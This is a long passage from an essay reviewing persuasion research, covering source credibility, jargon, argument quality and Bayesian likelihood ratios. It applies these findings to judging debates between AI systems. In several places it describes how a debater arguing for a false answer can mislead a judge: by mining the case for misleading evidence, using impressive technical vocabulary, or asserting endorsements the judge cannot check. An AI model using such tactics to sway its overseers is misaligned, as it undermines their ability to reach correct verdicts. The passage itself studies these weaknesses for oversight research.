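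The same researchers then tested whether readers notice flaws in the support for an outcome's likelihood when its desirability stays the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read three arguments for a new oral exam, to be introduced either at their own university the following year or at Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, but half the students read versions with planted flaws. In the flawed versions, the university where grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The evidence for better teaching came from a teacher instead of the education ministry, and the evidence on salaries from a hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

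The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students whose own university was supposedly introducing the exam. With 30 students reading each kind of argument, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so this null result is weak evidence by itself. The thoughts that students listed are stronger evidence, because only 2 of 302 were about the flaws. Half the students had no planted flaws to find, but the other 30 almost never objected that a change in teaching methods could explain the entire rise in grades.

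Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, separately varied the support for the likelihood of the consequences, the support for their desirability, and readers' involvement. Strong arguments that the consequences were desirable made texts more persuasive, but better support for their likelihood made no difference. Involvement did not change either result. Hustinx and her colleagues suggest that flaws in arguments about likelihood are harder to see, which seems plausible. A student knows immediately that she would like a higher salary, but she has to think of the tutorials as a rival explanation to see what is wrong with the argument about grades.

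Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from actual studies and found that some mentioned consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, or even undesirable. Arguments that mention undesirable consequences are really counterarguments. A student who reads that the exam increases anxiety may turn against it for that reason, without noticing any flaw in the reasoning. An irrelevant argument and a counterargument should affect an involved reader differently, which may partly explain why Johnson and Eagly found such unstable results for weak arguments. The paper offers guidelines for building strong and weak arguments from explicit normative criteria, as the Nijmegen researchers had done with their planted flaws.

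It is reasonable to consider desirability when deciding what to do. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) compares the argument that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the argument that it will increase listening to reggae. If both outcomes are equally likely, the first is a much stronger argument against legalization. But desirability has no bearing on whether a letter is genuine or which suspect committed a crime. Researchers use questions of this second kind to measure verdict accuracy. A judge can answer them only by assessing likelihood, and readers in the Nijmegen experiments were bad at noticing flaws in arguments about likelihood. Those two experiments, both on university policy, are weak support for a general conclusion, and a judge whose whole task is to find the error may do better than a student reading about exams.

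### Strength as a likelihood ratio

Critical questions help find flaws, but they don't settle how much a flaw matters. Formal logic doesn't help much either. "This drug is safe, because no side effects have appeared in trials" is logically invalid, since the premise could be true and the conclusion false, but it may be an excellent argument if there have been many careful trials. "God exists, because God exists" is valid but should persuade nobody.

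Hahn and Oaksford propose to measure an argument by how much it should change a person's degree of belief. Let *C* be a claim and *e* the evidence offered for it. The *likelihood ratio* is

*P*(*e* | *C*) / *P*(*e* | not *C*),

which is the probability of finding this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless, because it would turn up just as often either way. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities, then takes a simple form:

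odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a safe drug always gets through a trial without visible side effects, and an unsafe one gets through half the time. One clean trial then multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 2, and five independent clean trials multiply them by 2⁵, or 32. If nobody has run a trial, the absence of reported side effects leaves the odds unchanged. In all three cases the argument is that the drug is safe because no side effects have been reported, so logical form alone cannot show which argument is strongest.

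The ratio also measures an argument's strength separately from how convinced someone is after hearing it. A person who was already sure of a claim will still be sure after hearing a useless argument for it. Two people who start from very different odds can agree on the ratio, and therefore on how good the argument is, and still disagree about the claim.

Let's apply this to the letter dated 1791, with made-up numbers. *C* is the claim that it is genuine. Three-quarters of this dealer's letters have turned out to be genuine, so the odds start at 3. The first side shows that the handwriting, ink and spelling all fit the period. Suppose all three fit in 95 percent of genuine letters and in 90 percent of forgeries, because most forgers who try to sell such letters are competent. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 3.17. Six paragraphs of accurate, expert analysis should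 therefore raise the judge's probability for *C* only from 75 to 76 percent.

The other side then points out that the watermark belongs to a mill that opened in 1804. Suppose 20 percent of forgeries have a watermark that appears to be too late, compared with 1 percent of genuine letters, where somebody has misidentified the mill or its opening date. The ratio is 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, and the odds fall to 0.16. The letter now has about a 14 percent chance of being genuine. (Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that a forger's skill with handwriting, ink and spelling is unrelated to his choice of paper. If it isn't, the second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence into account.)

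Suppose a judge underrates forgers. She thinks a forger gets each of the three features right only half the time, independently of the others. She therefore expects one forgery in eight, or 12.5 percent, to have all three right, and her ratio for the first side's argument is 0.95/0.125, or 7.6.

| Probability that the letter is genuine | Judge who knows how good forgers are | Judge who underrates forgers |
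|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 75% |
| After the handwriting, ink and spelling | 76% | 96% |
| After the watermark | 14% | 53% |

The second judge narrowly decides that the letter is genuine. No peripheral cue has influenced her. She has considered the content of both arguments and given the watermark exactly the right weight. But she is mistaken about how often a forgery would look like this, which neither debater mentioned.

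An argument with a ratio near 1 can persuade people because the evidence fits the claim so well. A judge has to think of the opposite claim, and know something about it, to see that the evidence fits it almost equally well. A pretest might not reveal the problem, because people who think about the handwriting may only observe that it matches, which is a favorable thought. Selective reporting can mislead people in a similar way. If an examiner compares forty features and reports only the six that match, each match may be real, but almost any forgery would match on six out of forty.

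Some argumentation theorists object that people seldom have numbers to put into the formula. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough numbers will often do, and that people can check how much precision a problem requires. In the letter example, if 80 percent of forgeries have the right handwriting, ink and spelling instead of 90 percent, the final probability changes only from 14 to 15 percent. The judge therefore needs only a rough estimate of that share, though one as low as 12.5 percent would reverse the verdict.

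A more serious limitation is that these probabilities are degrees of belief, so the ratio a judge calculates is only as good as her beliefs about the world. Hahn accepts this, since people can use probability theory, like logic, to check whether their beliefs are consistent but not whether their premises are true. Hahn does think the Bayesian standard is connected to truth, because formal results show that people who follow it minimize the squared error of their beliefs across all the possibilities they can entertain. But those results don't cover possibilities a judge has never considered, such as a certain kind of forgery.

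### Convincing reasons for false claims

Some false claims have good evidence behind them. In the letter example, 1 percent of genuine letters seem to have a watermark that is too late, and a judge who reasons perfectly will probably call those letters forgeries. Such misleading evidence would ordinarily be rare, but a debater arguing for a false answer can search the case for it and present whatever they find. Liu and colleagues had some of their debaters argue fallaciously on purpose, but a persuasive case for a false claim needn't contain any fallacy.

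Long arguments may also seem stronger than they are. Areni, in *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. Most everyday premises are only probable, and he proposes that people fail to allow for how the uncertainty accumulates when one step depends on another. Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. A judge may examine each step and reasonably accept it, yet the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Areni offers this as a postulate, not an experimental result, but even a diligent judge could easily make this mistake.

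Petty and Cacioppo expect their well-prepared student to get more exam answers right than the one who guesses. That is surely correct, but the prepared student studied accurate material. A debate judge gets much of her material from the debaters, and one of them may be arguing for a false answer.

A simple model shows what this means for verdict accuracy. Let *s* be the share of debates that a judge decides by the reasons, and suppose that she decides the rest by cues that favor the correct side half the time. Let *q* be the share of debates in which the wrong side has the reasons that she finds more convincing, even after careful thought. If *q* is the same in both kinds of debate, then

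verdict accuracy = *s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)/2.

If *q* is 0.3, a judge who decides half her debates by the reasons is right 60 percent of the time, and one who decides all of them by the reasons is right 70 percent of the time. More effort will get her past 70 percent only if it also helps her see through the false side's reasons, which would lower *q*. If *q* is 0.6, deciding all her debates by the reasons instead of half lowers her accuracy from 45 to 40 percent.

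So even judges who think carefully and ignore cues can be relied on only if false claims are harder to support convincingly than true ones. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which amounts to assuming that *q* will be small once an opponent has had a chance to reply. The comprehensive exam experiments can't test this assumption, because they had no correct verdict to compare the students' attitudes with.

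## How a cue can change the way an argument is read

A judge who decides a debate on the arguments may still be influenced by cues, because a cue can affect which arguments she finds convincing. If sounding like an expert makes a speaker's weak arguments seem stronger, it will help the wrong side whenever that side's speaker sounds like one, and making the judge think harder won't necessarily correct the error.

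### One variable, five roles

In the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a variable that serves as a cue can also serve as an argument, change how much people think, or change the direction of their thinking. People often leave out these other roles when they summarize the model as a theory in which cues stop mattering once people think. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) adds a fifth role, changing how much people trust their own thoughts, and uses the source of a message to illustrate all five.

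People who are thinking very little use the source as a simple cue, as the uninvolved students in the 1981 exam experiment did with the Carnegie Commission label. When people think hard, they consider whether what they know about the source is evidence for the claim. It can be. For example, an endorser's attractiveness is a visual argument that a beauty product works, but it is not an argument for a savings account.

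Between these extremes, the source can affect how much people think. Petty and Briñol cite a 1995 experiment by Priester and Petty, in which people read a message more carefully when they had reason to doubt the source's trustworthiness. According to the two studies in *Source Expertise and Persuasion*, expertise raises scrutiny when people disagree with a message, because they expect a serious challenge from an expert, and lowers it when they agree, because they expect inadequate support from a nonexpert. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with an unimportant task read carefully only when the cue conflicted with the arguments.

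The source can also affect how much people trust their own thoughts. Briñol, Petty and Tormala gave people strong arguments for phosphate detergents, then revealed that the source was either a government consumer agency or a major phosphate manufacturer. Both groups had equally favorable thoughts, but those told it was the agency were more confident in their thoughts and more persuaded. When arguments are weak, the same process can make a credible source less persuasive. In later experiments on a new painkiller, people who had read weak arguments liked the product less if they then learned that the arguments came from a federal agency than if they learned that they came from a 14-year-old's class report, apparently because the agency's name made them surer of their objections.

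A model that gives one variable so many roles is hard to test, but Petty and his colleagues do specify in advance when two of those roles should occur. If source information comes before the message, it should bias people's thoughts. It should affect their confidence in those thoughts only if it comes after the message, which is what Tormala, Briñol and Petty found in 2007.

### Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment

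Chaiken and Maheswaran tested for this bias in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a favorable description of a new telephone answering machine, the "XT-100". The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet from the retail chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two.

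To make the task important to some participants, the researchers told them that they were among only a few respondents, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that they were part of a large group, that their individual opinions didn't matter, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. Everyone then gave an opinion of the machine and listed their thoughts about the description. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the results for each combination.

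| Task | Arguments | What affected attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Any | The source |
| Important | Clear, and in conflict with the source | The arguments |
| Important | Clear, and in line with the source | The arguments and, separately, the source |
| Important | Ambiguous | The arguments and the source, which also affected thoughts about the machine |

When strong arguments came from Kmart or weak ones came from *Consumer Reports*, careful readers ignored the source, as the simple picture of the ELM would suggest. When the source and the arguments agreed, careful readers gave some weight to both, but the source did not change what they thought of the arguments. It did so only when the message was ambiguous, in which case careful readers had more favorable thoughts about the same description if they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*.

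A reader's expectations of a source can affect how she interprets an ambiguous message, because she can take its claims in more than one way and has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose somebody says that the ink on the letter dated 1791 "fits the period". A judge may assume that he has ruled out modern ink if he is a document examiner, but only that he thinks it looks old if he is a history student. The watermark argument is clearer, so it leaves much less to interpret, no matter who makes it.

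This kind of bias takes effort. Readers whose task was unimportant agreed more with *Consumer Reports*, but their thoughts about the machine were no different. A study of mood, *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), fits this account. Sad people usually read more carefully than happy ones, and when the message was ambiguous, a credible source biased sad readers' thoughts more than happy readers'.

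Researchers have found similar effects in politics. In a 2003 experiment by Ziegler and Diehl, strong messages persuaded people more than weak ones regardless of which politician they came from, but an ambiguous message drew more favorable thoughts and more agreement when it came from the politician they preferred. Chung and Waheed (2016), in *"Biased" Systematic and Heuristic Processing of Politicians' Messages*, gave 183 American students statements on the Cuban embargo and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and attributed them to a 2008 presidential candidate whom the student either favored or didn't. The candidate's name affected opinions directly among students with little interest in politics, while among interested students it affected their thoughts about the message, which in turn affected their opinions. Chung and Waheed chose issues they expected to be unfamiliar, since arguments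 on unfamiliar issues are harder to judge. They did not compare these with familiar issues, though, so Ziegler and Diehl's experiment is better evidence that ambiguity matters.

Chaiken and Maheswaran, like Chung and Waheed, asked readers for their attitudes before their thoughts, so some of the thoughts may be justifications of attitudes already reported, as in Chaiken's 1980 experiment. Justification would not easily explain why the source affected careful readers' thoughts only when the message was ambiguous. Still, the possibility makes it less certain that the source changed attitudes by changing thoughts than that it changed attitudes at all.

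### High expectations and inferred expertise

A credible source can also raise the standard that people hold arguments to. Bohner, Ruder and Erb (2002), in *When expertise backfires*, proposed that people judge plainly bad arguments more harshly from an expert than from a nonexpert, because they expect better from an expert. They also proposed that people interpret ambiguous arguments in the expert's favor. Their results supported both predictions. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment, careful readers who got bad arguments from an expert merely ignored the source. Expertise did not make plainly bad arguments more persuasive to careful readers in either study.

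Arguments also affect how people judge the source. In the 1981 experiment, they changed students' ratings of the author's expertise, even though the question told students to disregard what he had said. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, point out that this complicates the usual interpretation of the experiment. Involved students may have inferred from the strong arguments that the author was an expert, and then trusted him because experts are usually right. They would still have been using that heuristic, but judging his expertise from the message instead of the label.

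Reimer and his colleagues gave 97 psychology students at the University of Basel an article that proposed fewer compulsory credits in biological psychology. They described its author as either a psychology student finishing his master's degree or a younger chemistry student. Describing him as the psychology student raised ratings of his expertise by about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, while strong arguments raised them by about 1.6. Only the strength of the arguments affected readers' attitudes.

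Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005), in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, estimated how much of the effect of argument quality on attitudes came from better arguments making their author seem more expert. In a similar experiment with 100 students, the standardized effect fell from 0.54 to 0.38 when the researchers took perceived expertise into account, so about 30 percent of it may have been indirect. In two follow-up studies, this indirect effect was more important for people who considered themselves less expert. But the researchers did not vary perceived expertise independently of the arguments, and students who liked the proposal may have rated its author more highly for that reason, so the 30 percent is best taken as a rough upper limit.

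One group of students in the 2005 paper was told nothing about the author but still rated him as much more expert when his arguments were strong. A judge of a debate between two anonymous AI systems may likewise infer from one good argument that a debater knows the subject, and then judge its next argument too leniently.

### The unimodel

If cues can work like arguments, and arguments can change how people see the source, the two may not be very different. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that both are evidence. Suppose Dr. Smith, an environmental specialist, says we should ban freon from household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes we should ban anything that destroys the ozone layer. Another has no view about ozone but believes experts are usually right. Each combines a general rule with a piece of evidence and reaches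 the same conclusion.

Kruglanski and Thompson call this theory the *unimodel*. They compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller, which should work alike if the dose is the same. Persuasion experiments have not matched cues and arguments in this way. In all 13 of the influential experiments they reviewed, the cue looked easier to process than the arguments, and it never came after them. Involvement may therefore have increased the effect of arguments only because they were harder to process. If so, a long and demanding cue should also have more effect on people who are thinking hard.

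The experiments used a letter in favor of comprehensive exams from a Mr. Whittaker. A one-page résumé presented him as a specialist in either university curricula or elementary school physical education. All the students read the same six arguments, four fairly weak and two strong. In the first experiment, the exams would be introduced either at the students' own university or only at other universities. In the second and third, the exams would always be introduced at their own university, but half the students had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. The third experiment also included a version with two sentences in place of the résumé.

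The table shows how much more favorable students were when Whittaker was the curriculum expert, on a scale from −4 to 4. The students who were thinking less were either uninvolved or busy with the number.

| Experiment | Information about the source | Students thinking less | Students thinking more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One page | −0.53 | 1.17 |
| 2 | One page | −0.74 | 1.45 |
| 3 | One page | −1.08 | 1.86 |
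| 3 | Two sentences | 1.86 | 1.09 |

Expertise had a clear effect on distracted students when it was described in two sentences. A page-long description helped Whittaker only with students who were able and motivated to read it properly.

A fourth experiment, with 174 students, used short arguments in place of the cue. The students read two one-sentence arguments for the exams and then a letter with six longer ones, and the researchers varied the quality of each set separately. For uninvolved students, strong short arguments raised agreement by 1.27 points over weak ones, but strong long arguments raised it by only 0.08. For involved students, the differences were 0.20 for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The short arguments had the same pattern of effects as the source label in 1981. They always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect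 of order.

The negative numbers in the table are a problem for the unimodel. Students who hardly took in the résumé should not have been influenced by it, yet in all three experiments they preferred the physical education specialist, and in the third the difference came close to significance. The theory doesn't explain this preference, and the statistical case for the theory partly depends on it. If the résumé had made no difference to students who were thinking less, the *F* ratio for the interaction would have been about 2.3 in the first experiment and 3.0 in the second, instead of 4.78 and 6.88, and both would have fallen short of the roughly 3.9 needed for significance. The third experiment would still have supported the unimodel, but barely.

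### Replies from the dual-process side

Dual-process theorists can explain the résumé's effect as biased thinking. Whittaker's letter mixed weak and strong arguments, and Chaiken and Maheswaran had shown that credibility biases careful readers of such a mixture. Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated this objection and checked the thoughts students had listed. The long résumé influenced students through their thoughts about the exams in general and new arguments they came up with themselves, not through their thoughts about Whittaker's six arguments. The two-sentence version did influence them through their thoughts about the six arguments, as in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment.

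This answers the objection only if elaboration is limited to thinking about the arguments in the message. In *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, Briñol and Petty (2015) say that elaboration, strictly speaking, means adding something of one's own to the information provided. Thinking of new arguments about the exams does that. By this definition, the résumé did bias elaboration, and the result is consistent with the ELM.

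The ELM also distinguishes cues by what they do, whereas Kruglanski and Thompson define a cue as any information from outside the message's arguments, so a page about Whittaker's career counts as one. For Petty and Briñol, a careful reader who works through that page and concludes that he knows about university exams is treating his expertise as an argument. In a note that mentions the unimodel, they reply that their own list of processes is more useful for distinguishing the steps in a judgment. That is a claim about which description helps researchers more, and it would be hard to settle by experiment.

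A more testable disagreement is over the ELM's postulate that attitudes last longer when people have thought about the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest that careful thought about a source might make attitudes last just as long. They point out that a 1985 experiment often cited for the ELM's view can't show which view is right, because it always paired strong arguments with a prestigious source and weak arguments with an unprestigious one.

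Whichever description is better, Kruglanski and Thompson found that researchers had mostly tested brief, easy cues, and so had little basis for saying that careful thought reduces the influence of cues in general. An elaborate display of expertise may impress a diligent judge more than a lazy one. A good argument that takes only two sentences, like the one about the watermark, may persuade even a judge who isn't trying very hard.

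### When a cue is good evidence

For Kruglanski and Thompson, evidence is relevant to a person who believes in a rule that connects it to the conclusion. A devout reader may find scripture more relevant than a flawless secular argument. This describes how people are persuaded, but not whether they should be. To judge that, we can give a cue a likelihood ratio, as we can an argument. It is reasonable to rely on a cue that appears much more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

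People can sometimes judge this for themselves. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students read no arguments about comprehensive exams. They learned only that 80 percent of students in a poll supported the exams, or that 80 percent opposed them. The poll had covered either ten students or 1,000. Students whom the exams would affect were more persuaded by the large poll, while the others gave both polls the same weight. The affected students were right to see a difference. If opinion is evenly split, at least eight of ten randomly chosen students will take the same side about 11 percent of the time, but a majority of 80 percent among 1,000 is practically impossible. Even so, the large poll is good evidence only of what students think. How strongly it counts for or against the exams themselves depends on how well students judge such things.

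How informative a cue is also depends on the setting. Suppose that 60 percent of correct opinions about old letters use the technical vocabulary of a document examiner, and 20 percent of wrong ones do. Correct opinions are then three times as likely to use it, so a judge who starts with even odds should give such an opinion a 75 percent chance of being correct. Now suppose that anybody can easily produce the vocabulary, and 90 percent of both correct and wrong opinions use it. It is no longer evidence of correctness, but a judge who learned her rule in the first setting will still go to 75 percent. If people with bad cases use the vocabulary more, because they have little else to offer, she should count it against them.

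She should also count a good cue only once. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's ambiguous condition, the source affected careful readers' attitudes both directly and through their thoughts about the machine. If the source deserves a ratio of 3, a reader who judges the arguments three times as strong because of the source, and then multiplies by 3 again because the source is credible, ends up with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent instead of 75.

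A cue stays informative only if the wrong side has trouble producing it. Approval from *Consumer Reports* is evidence of a product's quality because the manufacturer can't grant it to itself. But a debater can easily write that *Consumer Reports* approved a product, and a debater trained to win has an incentive to learn which claims like this persuade judges. A mention of the magazine is therefore much better evidence for a judge who can check it than for one who has only the debater's word.

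## Apparent expertise and technical language

A judge who can't follow the chemistry of ink has good reason to ask which side knows more about it. But telling a real expert from a fake one mostly takes the knowledge the judge lacks. Degrees, job titles and publications help because they reflect what other experts thought of the speaker. Technical vocabulary is a weaker sign of expertise, since a language model can produce it on any subject.

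### Two scientists and a case about PCBs

In the 1981 exam experiment, the expert label mattered mainly to students with little reason to care. Jurors usually do care, but they may not be able to follow the evidence. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel studied that situation in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). They showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, a one-hour videotaped trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The defense admitted the exposure, so the only issue was whether PCBs had caused the illness. A biochemist testified for the plaintiff and an epidemiologist for the defense.

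The biochemist gave the same evidence in either simple or complex language. He described liver disease and liver cancer in animals in the simple version, and "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" in the complex one. The two versions were almost the same length, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged their content equivalent. His credentials also varied. Some jurors heard that he had degrees from prestigious universities, a post at a similarly prestigious one and 45 published articles on cancer. Others heard that he had degrees from obscure institutions, a job at a large state university and far fewer articles. The defense expert always had impressive credentials and used complex language. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the jurors gave individual verdicts without deliberating.

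| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex language, high credentials | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Complex language, moderate credentials | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Simple language, high credentials | 9 of 14 | 53% |
| Simple language, moderate credentials | 10 of 12 | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues had predicted that credentials would help the plaintiff only when the testimony was complex, and the table fits that prediction. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives verdicts as percentages (91, 64, 64 and 83), from which the counts above are derived. It reports that credentials made a significant difference when testimony was complex (*p* = 0.001), but Fisher's exact test on 11 of 12 against 10 of 16 gives a *p*-value of about 0.09 for an effect in the predicted direction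 and about 0.18 for an effect in either direction.

The interaction between credentials and complexity is better supported. The paper reports a *χ*² of 6.91, but the counts give about 4.4, still above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Even this lower figure treats the jurors as independent, although the researchers assigned them to conditions in 19 small viewing groups. The jurors' probability estimates show a clearer interaction (*F* = 12.99).

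Part of the interaction comes from an unpredicted result. When the language was simple, the expert with weaker credentials did somewhat better, though not significantly. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected a distinguished scientist to sound more technical and reacted badly when he didn't.

It's also unclear whether complex language stopped jurors from understanding the case. They answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, with no differences among the conditions. They may have remembered the testimony without being able to evaluate it, but the experiment didn't measure that directly. Because the trial had no known correct verdict, the results can't show whether relying on credentials made jurors more or less accurate.

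### How much credibility adds, and for whom

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), a meta-analysis, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It combined 53 data sets, covering about 4,500 people, in which researchers attributed the same message to a credible or a noncredible source. It included only studies that measured attitudes at least twice. Right after the message, people who thought it came from a credible source were 0.35 standard deviations more favorable to its position. By the second measurement, about two weeks later on average, the difference had fallen to 0.21.

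The effect depended a good deal on what people brought with them:

| Audience | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An effect of 0.75 means the average person who heard the credible source ended up more favorable than about 77 percent of those who heard the noncredible one. With an effect of 0.24, that figure is about 59 percent. Knowledge made a reliable difference only among people who had no prior attitude.

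Debate is meant for questions a judge can't answer unaided, so she will often be in the first row. The decay won't help her much either, because she gives her verdict immediately, when the effect is at its largest. Attitudes based on a message with no stated source hardly faded, which Kumkale and colleagues take as a sign that people with no other basis for a judgment had used credibility as a heuristic.

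The meta-analysis shows no sign of the smaller credibility effect that the ELM predicts when issues are personally relevant. Among people with prior attitudes, credibility had practically the same immediate effect on relevant issues (0.33) as on less relevant ones (0.31). Among people without prior attitudes, the effect was 0.73 on relevant issues and 0.62 on less relevant ones, though only two data sets in that group involved relevant issues.

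These averages probably overstate the effect of a modest difference in credentials. Kumkale and colleagues excluded studies in which people hadn't noticed the difference in credibility, and many experimenters compare sources whose credibility differs greatly. Researchers had also rarely varied argument strength, so the meta-analysis can't show how the effect of credibility compares with that of a good argument.

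### Degrees and gender in a murder trial

Two expert witnesses may well differ less in apparent expertise than a prestigious commission and a high school class. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, tested smaller differences in three mock-jury experiments with 1,853 people in total. The mock jurors read about a highway patrol officer accused of murder and the testimony of an expert who matched DNA on the victim's car door to the officer. The expert had either a bachelor's degree or a PhD in molecular biology. In experiments 1 and 2, the expert had either handled the evidence or only supervised the laboratory. In experiments 2 and 3, the expert was either a man or a woman.

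Jurors consistently gave higher expertise ratings to an expert with a PhD, but the degree had no significant effect on verdicts in any of the experiments. Handling the evidence made guilty verdicts more likely in the first experiment but not in the second. The expert's gender didn't affect verdicts either. In the second experiment, jurors found a man's explanation less satisfying if he had only a bachelor's degree, while a woman's degree made no difference, but this pattern was not significant in the third. Gittings and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies on gender. One found that women had less influence than men when the evidence was complex, and another found that women gained influence as evidence became more complex.

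Jurors' satisfaction with the explanation did predict their verdicts. Each additional point on a seven-point scale went with odds of a guilty verdict that were 1.4 to 1.9 times as high. But jurors gave their verdicts before rating the explanation, so some may have rated it highly because they had already agreed with it. The result therefore doesn't establish that jurors follow the message and ignore the messenger.

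The third experiment tested cause and effect by giving some jurors a worse delivery of the explanation. The evidence and conclusion were the same, but the expert spoke less confidently and clearly and kept saying "like", so only peripheral cues differed. The poorer delivery lowered satisfaction only from 6.06 to 5.67 and had no significant overall effect on verdicts. It did make the witness seem less expert, and jurors who thought the witness had more expertise were more likely to convict. Gittings and colleagues take this as an indirect effect on verdicts, but the link between perceived expertise and convictions is only a correlation.

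These null results for credentials are consistent with those of Cooper and colleagues, who also found no significant effect when the testimony was easy to follow. Gittings and colleagues didn't vary how technical the testimony was, and jurors were very satisfied with the original explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that modest differences in credentials matter little as long as people feel they understood the expert.

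### How jargon hides a gap

Jargon can make people feel they have had a proper explanation when they haven't. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In one example, people read about why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation just repeated that crushing candy can produce light, while a complete explanation traced the steps from the static electricity that crushing produces to the release of visible light. Some versions included jargon, such as a circular explanation in which "charged leptons" collided.

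Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even though it added almost no information. In one experiment that tested both circular and complete explanations, adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular ones by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with the complete ones unchanged (−0.04). In other experiments, replacing plain words with jargon made complete explanations less satisfying. Jargon also usually made explanations harder to understand.

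Cruz and Lombrozo think laypeople notice that a circular explanation is missing something when it contains no jargon, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills the gap. For example, someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" would suppose that these mechanisms are the missing part of the explanation. Readers did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis" had this effect, so readers can't have been relying on knowledge of what the words meant.

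Jargon made the writer seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise therefore can't by itself explain the difference.

When people had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation covered, the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations shrank from about 0.95 points to 0.55. When people instead had to explain the phenomenon themselves, it shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Both methods make the gap in a circular explanation easier to notice, but roughly half the effect remained.

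An explanation can be satisfying without being persuasive, and the evidence on belief is more mixed. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, an experiment on misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms, found that pseudoscientific content increased perceived credibility, but its effects were generally limited. People also react differently to technical terms. In *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, one participant believed the claim that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen". Another said she would want to look up unfamiliar words like these.

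Huang and Wang (2024) tested jargon in corrections of false claims about climate change. Jargon made the corrections more effective among readers asked to focus on accuracy and less effective among readers given no particular goal. A simple cue should show the opposite pattern, because it should work best on people who put in little effort. Readers aiming for accuracy processed the correction more systematically and found it more credible when it contained jargon, so telling a debate judge to aim for accuracy may not protect her from being swayed by technical language. But jargon in a true correction may also be informative, in which case the careful readers were right to respond to it.

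Plain language also has advantages. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes an "easiness effect", in which simpler texts seem more credible than they should and make readers less inclined to consult an expert. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, jargon did not reduce a scientist's credibility or perceived expertise, but avoiding it made the scientist seem more honest and well-meaning. A debater could therefore gain from either technical or plain language, depending on the judge and the quality of the debater's explanation.

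Knowing the subject may not be enough protection either. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, which repeated research on irrelevant neuroscience, found that experts were no better than nonexperts at telling good explanations from bad ones.

### Labels on AI-written messages

Researchers can now isolate the effect of a stated source by having an AI model write a message and telling different readers different things about who wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favor of four policies that most people had no firm views on, such as allowing colleges to pay athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others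 that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who thought a human expert had written them moved 1.04 points more than those who thought an AI had, with a 95 percent interval from −0.80 to 2.89. The effects with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. Among older readers, however, the AI label reduced persuasion compared with the human label. The labels made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the messages were.

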